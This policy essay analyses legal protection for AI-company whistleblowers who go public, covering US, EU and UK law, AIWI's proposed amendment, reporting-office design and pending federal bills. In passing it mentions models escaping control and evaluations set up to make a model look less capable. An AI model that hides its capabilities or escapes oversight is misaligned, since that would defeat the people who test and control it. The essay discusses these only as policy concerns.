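A much broader law protects federal employees. *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*, a 2015 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Robert MacLean, an air marshal who guarded passenger flights for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In July 2003 the agency briefed him on a plot to hijack planes. A few days later it cancelled all overnight missions until early August from Las Vegas, where he was based.

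MacLean asked a supervisor why, and learned that the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He then called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him there was "nothing that could be done". So he told an MSNBC reporter. Several members of Congress criticised the cancellations after the story appeared, and within 24 hours the TSA put the marshals back on the flights.

The agency learned he was the source only after he criticised its dress code on television in 2004. He was in disguise, but colleagues recognised his voice. The agency fired him in 2006. The Supreme Court ruled for him 7–2 in January 2015, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*.

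The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, protects "any disclosure" of lawbreaking or of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It doesn't generally limit who can receive a disclosure, so an employee can go to a journalist. It makes exceptions for disclosures "specifically prohibited by law" and for information that an executive order keeps secret for defence or foreign affairs. A TSA regulation prohibited MacLean's disclosure, but the Court held that a regulation is not a "law" in this sense. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the Act by writing a regulation that prohibits whistleblowing.

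A private employer can do something similar. Boeing's rule against talking to the media was only a company policy, but the auditors lost their jobs for breaking it.

Because the two laws differ, a government scientist at CAISI who ran the engineer's test and got the same answer might have more freedom to warn the public than the engineer would. He would still have to be careful about which details he disclosed, because a criminal statute limits what federal employees can reveal about companies' trade secrets.

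### Free speech and labour law

The First Amendment limits only what the government can do to a speaker, so an AI company can generally fire someone for talking to a newspaper without violating the Constitution. Some states give employees more protection. Connecticut, for example, lets private-sector employees sue if their employer punishes them for speech that the First Amendment would protect from the government, as long as the speech doesn't substantially interfere with their work. But an employer could argue that leaking confidential test results is substantial interference.

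The First Amendment protects newspapers far better than their sources. Journalists can usually publish important information that they obtained lawfully, even if the source broke a promise to keep it secret. A source can sometimes hold a newspaper to a promise of anonymity. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a man after promising not to, he lost his job as a result, and the Supreme Court allowed him to sue them. Such a promise helps, but it doesn't stop an employer from working out who talked.

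Labour law offers narrower help. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the federal law on workers who act together. According to the NLRB's *Concerted Activity*, employers can't punish employees for joining with co-workers to talk to the media about problems in their workplace. The law can also protect a single employee who acts for others or tries to start group action. Employees can lose this protection if they knowingly and maliciously make false claims, or if they publicly disparage the company's products without relating their complaints to a labour dispute.

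That last limit probably defeats version A, because an unsafe model is a product. The engineer would have a better case if she and two colleagues told a reporter that managers were making safety staff work through the night to finish tests before a launch. That complaint would concern working conditions, though the protection might not cover the test results. Managers and supervisors can't use this law, according to the legal publisher JD Supra, so it excludes some of the people who know most.

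The NLRB has also used this law against gagging clauses. Open Casebook's *Protected Concerted Activity* describes *McLaren Macomb*, a 2023 decision in which the board held that employers can't offer severance agreements that broadly forbid disparaging the company. The decision reversed two rulings the board had made under President Trump. A later board could reverse it too, so staff should check whether it still stands before relying on it.

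A few safety statutes have protected workers who went to the press. In *Donovan v. R.D. Andersen Construction* (1982), a federal judge in Kansas held that the Occupational Safety and Health Act covered a worker's complaint to a newspaper about unsafe working conditions. The Labor Department has sometimes read nuclear and environmental whistleblower laws in a similar way. Each of these laws protects workers who raise concerns about the hazards it regulates, and Congress has passed no equivalent for AI models that endanger the public.

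### What publicity did to OpenAI's exit agreements

Publicity can change a company's behaviour when no official has stepped in. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit terms put departing staff's vested equity at risk. The terms banned staff from criticising the company for life and from mentioning that the ban existed.

The next day Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees they would keep their equity and releasing most of them from the ban.

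Probably no official recipient would have achieved this in a week. The whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements came two months later. But the press coverage gave nobody any legal rights. It didn't protect the people who had talked to Piper or stop another AI company from using the same terms.

The dispute was also unusually well suited to a newspaper. Anyone can understand a contract that threatens to take away an employee's shares, and OpenAI could drop the threat at little cost. In version A, readers would have to judge a disputed biological test, and the company would have to delay a product that might be worth billions. The TSA's retreat in 2003 was also cheap, since the agency mostly had to pay for hotel rooms. Both cases are well known partly because publicity worked, so they are weak evidence of how often it does. Silverman's account of the Boeing case doesn't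 mention any change at the company after the article.

### When European and British law protects public disclosure

The EU's whistleblower directive treats going public as a last resort. Article 15 protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they also told their employer, and seeing no appropriate action by the directive's deadline for feedback.

An employee can go public without reporting first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an "imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for example because it could cause irreversible damage. She can also go public if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or has little prospect of success in her particular case. The article's examples are cases where someone may destroy evidence or where the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

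The engineer's colleague in Dublin would still need to show a breach of EU law, which she could probably do in version A under the AI Act. If the launch were days away, she would also have a good argument for the imminent danger exception. The directive doesn't override the rules on classified information.

In the UK, an employee who goes to a newspaper must meet the same stricter conditions as one who reports to an unlisted body such as AISI. She must not be acting for personal gain, so she shouldn't sell her story. Her choice of recipient must also be reasonable, and a tribunal would probably want a better explanation for a call to a national newspaper than for a report to a government laboratory.

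### AIWI's July 2026 proposal

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no right to go public. On 15 July 2026, AIWI published a proposal by Gitau and colleagues to add one. It would protect a public disclosure if any of three conditions applied:

1. The employee has already reported through internal or external channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
2. She reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
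3. She reasonably believes that reporting through those channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal excludes disclosures of classified information. Gitau and colleagues argue that employees must now either stay within channels that may not work or go public and lose all protection. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation. In their view, companies could innovate without burdensome rules, and insiders could alert the public if a risk appeared.

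AIWI's other guide from the same month gives the opposite advice. Ganz and Koch, who also helped write the proposal, note that international best practice protects public disclosure in cases of grave danger or persistent inaction. They don't recommend this protection for the US because it would be "unprecedented" there. That overstates the case, since MacLean won after going to a reporter. The word is more accurate for private companies, and the idea would face a hard fight in Congress. But a lack of precedent is a weak reason to think the idea is bad, because a law for AI whistleblowers is itself new.

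The first condition is looser than Article 15. Under the directive, an employee who has told only her manager can't go public just because the manager did nothing, but under AIWI's version she could. Congress should follow the EU and normally require a report to an outside authority first. Otherwise a newspaper could learn of a serious danger before any official did.

The second condition needs a definition of "imminent". A company might release the engineer's model next Tuesday, while the first attack might come a year later. If courts measured the time until someone got hurt, the danger would rarely count as imminent. Measuring the time left to prevent the harm would make more sense. In version A, that time may run out on Tuesday, especially if users can download the model and the company can't take it back.

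### Does a missing regulator make reporting futile?

The third condition matters most for frontier AI. An employee in version A could say that every official report is futile because no state or federal office has clear power over the release.

If courts accepted that argument, a US employee with a reasonable concern about a lawful but dangerous model could go to a newspaper without reporting to any office first. Public disclosure would then become the normal route, even though the conditions on it were meant to make it a last resort. Accepting the argument would also be a factual mistake, because officials might still act. The Commerce Department might use export controls, as it did in June 2026, a state investigator might notice a violation that the employee had missed, or a senator might phone the chief executive.

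Making her try every one of them would be just as unreasonable, because the model might have been on sale for months by the time five had turned her down. MacLean's conduct suggests a better standard. He asked his supervisor, called the office that was supposed to investigate, and was told it could do nothing. An engineer who received a similar answer from the attorney general's office shouldn't have to try the others.

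The lack of a regulator should count as evidence that reporting to officials would be futile, but the employee should also have to explain why existing offices couldn't help in time. A written reply from an office saying it has no authority would be good evidence. Getting no reply would be weaker evidence, because an official may be investigating without telling her.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) requires member states to ensure that an authority that can't deal with a report sends it securely to one that can and promptly tells the whistleblower. American employees have no such general guarantee, so it is easier for them to show that reporting to an authority would be futile.

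### Dangerous information and mistaken alarms

AIWI's exclusion for classified information would probably not cover the test result in version A, because a private company ran the test. That is true even if the result explains exactly how to make the model help with a biological weapon. A reporter might understand that the prompts are dangerous and leave them out, but an employee who posted everything online would have no editor to remove them.

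Congress could protect the disclosure of only as much detail as the public needs to understand the danger. The government made a similar distinction in MacLean's case when it accepted that the law didn't require a ban on revealing that marshals would miss important flights, as long as nobody said which flights. The engineer could likewise say that the model failed a biological weapons test without publishing the jailbreak. If the model is already on sale, though, even that would show attackers which product to try, so the case for going public is stronger before a release than after one.

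The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers. Unless Congress extended that immunity too, AIWI's amendment could protect the engineer's job but still leave her open to a lawsuit over the documents.

The other objection is that employees would raise false alarms. The government told the U.S. Supreme Court that protecting MacLean would leave security secrets to the "idiosyncratic judgment" of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, who often wouldn't know the reasons for a decision. The Court called these concerns legitimate but said Congress or the president would have to address them.

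The same worry applies to an AI company. The engineer may have tested an early version of the model without knowing that another team has since fixed its safeguards. If she tells an agency, specialists can discover the fix quietly, but if she goes to a newspaper, the company may have to reveal confidential details to defend itself, and the public may take the next warning less seriously.

The requirement of a reasonable belief would exclude careless claims but protect some honest mistakes. Congress could make such mistakes less common by requiring employees to tell the company or an authority first whenever there is time, so that someone can point out what they have missed. The bill offers no bounty for going public, and its remedies compensate people whose employers retaliate, so it is an exaggeration to say that it would reward false alarms. On balance, the proposal is worth adopting, with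 amendments that normally require employees to report to an authority first and that limit the dangerous detail they can disclose.

### Versions A and B

The table shows whether each law would protect someone who took the story straight to a newspaper without reporting it anywhere else.

| Law | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Section 806, at a listed company | No | No, after *Tides* |
| California's SB 53 and section 1102.5 | No | No |
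| Federal labour law | Probably not | Probably not, unless staff are protesting about working conditions |
| EU directive, for a colleague in Dublin | Probably, if the release is close | The same for the danger; the false statement alone would normally have to go to an authority first |
| UK law, for a colleague in London | Possibly, as an exceptionally serious failure | Possibly, on the same ground |
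| AIWI's proposed amendment | Probably, if the danger counts as imminent | Probably, on the same condition |

The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. In version A, the engineer should therefore use the official routes first and ask each office to confirm in writing what it can and can't do. She may still decide that a danger to many lives matters more than her job, and it would be hard to call that unreasonable. But she should decide with a lawyer and assume that no American law will protect her. She should keep the jailbreak out of anything she gives a journalist, and she shouldn't use her work computer, which is how Boeing caught Tides and Neumann. Resigning first wouldn't end her duty to keep trade secrets.

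In version B, she has more to lose by going to the press. She can make a well-protected report of the false statement to the attorney general, or to the SEC if it misled investors, and both can demand the test result. If she also leaks the story and the company fires her, it will cite the leak as the reason, and she may lose a retaliation case she would otherwise have won. A newspaper might expose the lie sooner, so the choice is harder if the launch is only days away. If she has more time, she should let the investigators ask for the result first.

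## Designing a body to receive reports

Many whistleblowers who report to outsiders first report inside their organisation. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 people in 15 industries who reported wrongdoing between 1978 and 2020. Half made their first report outside the organisation and at least 25 made their last report outside it, so at least ten must have started inside and later gone outside. At least 17 of the 30, and possibly 20, suffered retaliation (57% to 67%).

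Beri and Baker drew their cases at random, but from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by an advocacy group. People who settle a problem quietly with a manager don't get onto such lists, so the share of outside reports is probably too high. The sample also leaves out people whose reports achieved nothing and people who kept quiet. With only 30 cases, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from a third to two-thirds, even if the sample were perfectly representative.

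The study is still useful for designing an office because it shows what whistleblowers had to overcome. In at least 12 cases, the person doubted that anyone would act on the report. The number could be as high as 25, since the records were often unclear on this point. Most of the 30 whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem, and ongoing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years. An office designed for cases like these could take months over each one, but the engineer in version A may have two weeks.

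### What a recipient needs

A new office needs a statute that names it as a recipient of reports and protects the people who send them. The statute should let individuals report dangers as well as past incidents, or it would not cover version A. Lawmakers should also extend the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to reports of danger, so that the engineer could safely send her test files as well as a letter.

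The body's staff must be able to tell a real danger from a faulty test. For version A, it needs people who can reproduce a jailbreak and biologists with security clearances who can judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker.

A promise of confidentiality is not enough to protect people who report. Only four people in Beri and Baker's sample sought anonymity, and two were later exposed. An AI office would also hold instructions for misusing powerful models, so hackers would want access to its files as much as employers would. It should store names separately from technical material so that the scientist who repeats a test never learns who made the report.

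The office needs power to investigate, partly to protect whistleblowers. If officials can demand documents, an engineer only has to tell them which test records to request. Otherwise, she will feel pressure to copy the evidence herself, and much of her legal risk comes from copying files.

Somebody must then be able to act on the report. An office that can't delay a release should have a legal duty to pass an urgent report, within days, to an official who can. That official should have to record a decision and the reasons for it, so that the referral leads to a decision.

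Finally, the office should have to answer reports. The EU AI Office promises feedback within three months, which is reasonable for most complaints but too slow for one about a launch two weeks away. An urgent report needs a reply within two or three days, even if only to say that the office has no authority over the matter, so that the engineer knows to go elsewhere.

### NASA's reporting system for pilots

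Advocates of a separate reporting office often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood their approach instructions and flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

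The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports, and the FAA pays for it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. Its analysts can phone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, add the report to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

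The separation works because the regulator, the FAA, has agreed to it and gives reporters two protections that NASA couldn't offer by itself. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish people, except over accidents and crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty for it.

An AI version with no regulator behind it could still collect warnings, remove names and tell every developer about a jailbreak that one of them had found. But the FAA's bargain would do little for the engineer, because she is reporting her employer's decision, not her own mistake. Only a law against retaliation can give her the protection she needs from the company. Hiding her identity would also be harder than hiding a pilot's, since thousands of pilots fly similar routes but only a few people may have seen her test.

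A reporting system also depends on someone fixing the hazard. Airlines often act on a NASA alert without an order because they don't want to lose a plane. An AI company has a weaker motive to delay a profitable model whose dangers would fall mostly on people outside the company. NASA's system is therefore a good model for handling reports, but it doesn't show that a reporting office can replace a regulator.

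### The main proposals

A legislature could write secure handling and a duty to reply into any of the main proposals. They differ more in the other requirements.

| Proposal | Would the law protect a report to it? | Expertise | Power to investigate | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger state attorney general | Already does in California | Would have to hire it | Yes, over suspected violations | Through a court, if the company broke a law |
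| Safety institute with a statutory role | Yes, if the statute names it | Strong | None unless Congress adds it | None, so it must refer |
| Separate whistleblower office | Yes, if the statute names it | Would have to hire it | Depends on the statute | None, so it must refer |
| Advice line | Usually not | Good, if the right experts take part | None | None |
| Outside auditors or embedded evaluators | Only if a statute names them | Strong | Through their access to the company | None, so they must refer |
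| New regulator | Yes, if the statute names it | Would have to hire it | Yes | Yes |

**A stronger attorney general's office** would be the quickest to arrange in California, because SB 53 already protects covered employees who report there. The legislature could let the attorney general demand a test result after a credible warning, without first suspecting a violation. It could also require the office to send urgent cases to the Commerce Department. This wouldn't help employees in states without a similar law, and every state that copied it would compete for the same few technical experts.

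CAISI already has such experts, and if companies were legally required to give it access to their models, they couldn't respond to staff complaints by withholding that access. A bill from Senator Mark Warner, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, would require developers to give a National Security Agency centre access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. Congress could give CAISI the same right and, in the same statute, authorise it to receive whistleblower reports.

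The statute would also matter for continuity. CAISI's director left in July after three months in the job, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A government can also close an office that has no statute behind it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, gives the example of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks. The board could not compel evidence, but it produced a serious investigation of an intrusion into Microsoft's systems. A departmental memo abolished the board in January 2025, while it was investigating a breach of telephone networks.

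Beri and Baker favour a separate AI whistleblower office modelled on the SEC's. It would receive and investigate tips from the whole industry and pay successful whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty. They suggest a larger share than the SEC pays, because AI staff may give up very lucrative careers.

Such an office would suit version B well. It has a serious gap in version A, where the company has broken no rule, so there is no penalty to share with the engineer. Congress could instead offer a fixed payment for a warning that government testers confirm. But the engineer is already paid to find dangers, and Beri and Baker themselves doubt that people who already have that incentive, such as auditors, should get the same rewards as everyone else.

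### Advice before a report

An employee may want advice long before she is ready to accuse anyone. In a September 2024 article in MIT Technology Review, the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed an "AI safety hotline" where staff at AI companies could talk through a worry informally with an expert before deciding whether to report it. AIWI's Third Opinion service similarly puts insiders' anonymous questions to outside specialists.

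This could prevent some false alarms. The engineer could ask, without naming the model or the company, whether a certain jump in a biology score is alarming. An expert might point out a common flaw in that kind of test, or tell her that the result is worse than she thought. Either answer would help her, including in court, where she may later have to show that her belief was reasonable.

But sending details to an advice line is risky, because neither SB 53 nor the trade secret immunity covers a report to a biologist. The engineer should keep her question general, which limits how good the answer can be.

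Beri and Baker suggest putting an advice body inside the whistleblower office. That is probably the best arrangement, because the law could then treat a request for advice as a protected report. But the advisers should be a separate team and should need the employee's permission before passing anything to investigators. Otherwise people who only want a second opinion will stay away.

### Auditors and evaluators

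Unlike most government offices, outside auditors have a right to look inside the company. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would go furthest. It would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and it would report to the government at least every six months.

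An insider's tip could have legal consequences here. If the tip convinced the verifier that its last favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to send a further report to the government. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model.

The bill would do little to encourage such a tip. It does not ban retaliation, and private verifiers are not among SB 53's recipients. The company would receive the verifier's further report when the government does, including a detailed description of the information behind it. If only four people saw the test, that description could identify the engineer. The bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so a verifier that ignored a warning would mainly risk losing its licence.

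Congress could fix most of this by making verifiers protected recipients and letting them keep a source's details out of the company's copy of the report, but the company would still choose which verifier to hire.

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September, might hear concerns even earlier because they would work alongside the staff. The evaluators may need protection too. Gitau and colleagues point out that an evaluator might discover that a company had published only its flattering results, or had set up a test in a way that made the model look less capable. Gitau and colleagues want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

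### A new regulator

A regulator could receive the engineer's report, demand the test and delay the launch without asking another agency. It could also compare her report with the safety standards it had set.

The version most discussed in Washington may be less independent than it sounds. Lau and colleagues report that in July the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and can fine or expel them. An AI equivalent could probably pay for good technical staff, but an engineer reporting to it would be complaining about one of its funders. A court also might not regard a private body as "a federal authority" under SB 53, so any law creating the watchdog should name it as a protected recipient.

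### Who could report under the bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the Commerce Department, or an agency within it, a formal role in receiving reports. The table uses the July texts of the two bills and, for the third proposal, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary of a draft that Anthropic shared privately with members of Congress.

| | FRONTIER Act | Secure AI Development Act | Anthropic's draft |
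|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A new under secretary for AI security | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The Commerce Department |
| Can an employee report? | Yes, as a "member of the public", but only an incident | Individuals are not on the list | The summary mentions only reports by developers and evaluators |
| Must officials review the report? | Not if it comes from the public | Yes | Not covered in the summary |
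| Protection from retaliation | None | None in the section on reports | Yes, but the summary gives no details |
| Who could stop a dangerous model? | The commerce secretary | Nobody, once the developer has provided access | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |

The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for reporting "critical safety incidents". The bill defines these much as SB 53 does, except that stolen model weights or a loss of control would count even without any harm. Employees could use the channel, but their reports would count as reports from the public, which the under secretary "may" review. The under secretary would have to review every report from a developer.

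Version A would not qualify, because an alarming test result is not an incident. The bill has a separate channel for catastrophic risks, but only large developers could use it. The engineer could still write to the commerce secretary, though no official would have to read her letter. The secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, which is long enough to repeat her test.

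Congress could close this gap with a few small changes. It could open the catastrophic risk channel to individuals, require officials to review what they send, and add protection from retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that an earlier draft from the same sponsors had a whole title on whistleblowers, which they left out of the bill.

According to the same commentary, the reporting office would have no investigators and would depend on whatever a developer volunteered. That criticism is fair for smaller developers but overstated for the largest, since the under secretary could order an extra assessment when risks changed significantly and demand the supporting documents. An official who took the engineer's letter seriously could therefore have a verifier examine her test.

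Warner's bill defines a safety incident more broadly, covering any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. It invites reports from companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers, but doesn't mention individual employees. The engineer could ask a civil society group to report for her, though SB 53 wouldn't protect her for telling the group.

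NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing anything about a safety incident, which would give the company a chance to identify the whistleblower. As King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains, the bill would give the government access to a model but no power to block its release or require a fix.

According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would give Commerce a stronger power, letting it ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Outside evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours. Requiring a judge's approval would guard against political misuse but slow the process somewhat.

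Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would stop other federal agencies from suspending a model over this kind of danger. Employees would at least know which department had that power. But if the commerce secretary didn't want to act, employees couldn't persuade another agency to suspend the model instead.

### What would happen to state law

The sponsors aimed the FRONTIER Act's override of state law at SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But the text would only stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risk, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It doesn't mention retaliation against whistleblowers, so SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive. SB 53's anonymous internal channel is less certain to survive, because a company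 could argue that the monthly updates to employees are a form of risk disclosure.

General laws such as California's section 1102.5 would also remain in force, and employees could use them to report breaches of the new federal duties. A state attorney general who opted in could sue over those breaches and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day for each. A company that released a model in violation of its own safety framework and left it available for 30 days could owe $30 million, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

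Version B could become weaker, however. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, but the FRONTIER Act's ban applies only to the report a developer must publish with a new model. If the company put its false claim in a blog post before the launch, the engineer might have to rely on consumer protection or securities law.

This text will probably change. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill will also lapse with this Congress unless they pass first, and their sponsors could add employees when they reintroduce them.

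### How many staff would it need?

An office with strong powers can still fail if nobody reads the reports in time. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 staff sift these tips. If each works 1,600 hours a year, they have about two to three hours per tip.

As an illustration, an imaginary AI office spends three hours on a first reading of each report, which is close to the SEC's figure. It gives 100 reports a year a 40-hour technical review, then spends 300 hours fully investigating each one that is credible and serious. All of these numbers except the three hours are guesses.

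| | Mostly insiders report | The public reports too | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours of first reading | 3,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours of technical review | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Credible, serious cases | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Hours of full investigation | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Total hours | 13,000 | 40,000 | 19,000 |
| Staff needed | 8 | 25 | 12 |

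Opening the office to the public triples its staff but adds no serious cases, so a separate reporting channel for insiders would save a lot of money. The office could check that someone works at a frontier company without recording their name, though it would have to design that check carefully.

Annual averages also don't show the most difficult problem, which is handling urgent cases. A 300-hour investigation would take one person nearly eight weeks, so finishing it in the two weeks before a launch would require about four people working on nothing else. Two urgent cases in the same two weeks would occupy the entire staff of eight. The office should therefore be able to borrow scientists from CAISI or the national laboratories at short notice, and Congress should expect it to look overstaffed in a quiet month.

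### Should the recipient come before the regulator?

Congress could probably set up an office of a dozen people much faster than it could agree on safety rules for frontier AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares ways for countries to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. It describes whistleblower programmes as "relatively simple, precedented, and implementation-ready", but their effectiveness as unclear.

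An early office could start helping before any regulator existed. It could send version B to the SEC or an attorney general, and version A to Commerce. It could warn other developers about a shared weakness. Executives might also behave differently if they knew a government scientist had a copy of the test, because they could no longer claim after a disaster that nobody had foreseen it. Legislators would learn which dangers their rules needed to cover. Without reports from insiders, they have to rely on what companies choose to publish and on incidents too large to hide.

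One argument for creating the regulator before the reporting office is that an employee who contacts a powerless office takes much the same risk as one who contacts a powerful office, with less chance of achieving anything. If the first ten engineers to report lose their jobs and their models are released on schedule, the eleventh will keep quiet, even if Congress has created a proper regulator by then. Another is that the office would have no agreed standard for deciding which models are too dangerous, so two competent scientists could read the version A test and disagree about whether the company should wait.

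A reporting office could also become a political substitute for binding rules. It is cheap, and companies would accept it much more easily, so legislators could create one, announce that they had dealt with AI risk and move on. Aviation gives little reason to expect otherwise, because the FAA had been regulating airlines for years before NASA received its first report.

Creating the recipient first is still the better choice, as long as it can do more than collect reports. Employees already take risks to raise these concerns, so the realistic alternative for the next few years is offices that mostly weren't designed to receive them. But Congress should insist on protection from retaliation, the power to demand test results, and a named official who must answer an urgent referral within days. Without these, a new office could do more harm than good by attracting reports it can't use.

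Congress could also reduce the political danger by requiring the office to publish, every year, the number of credible warnings it received about dangers that no agency had the power to stop. Legislators would find it hard to claim that the reporting office was enough if the number reached ten, though the case for a new regulator would be weaker than many safety advocates believe if it stayed at zero.
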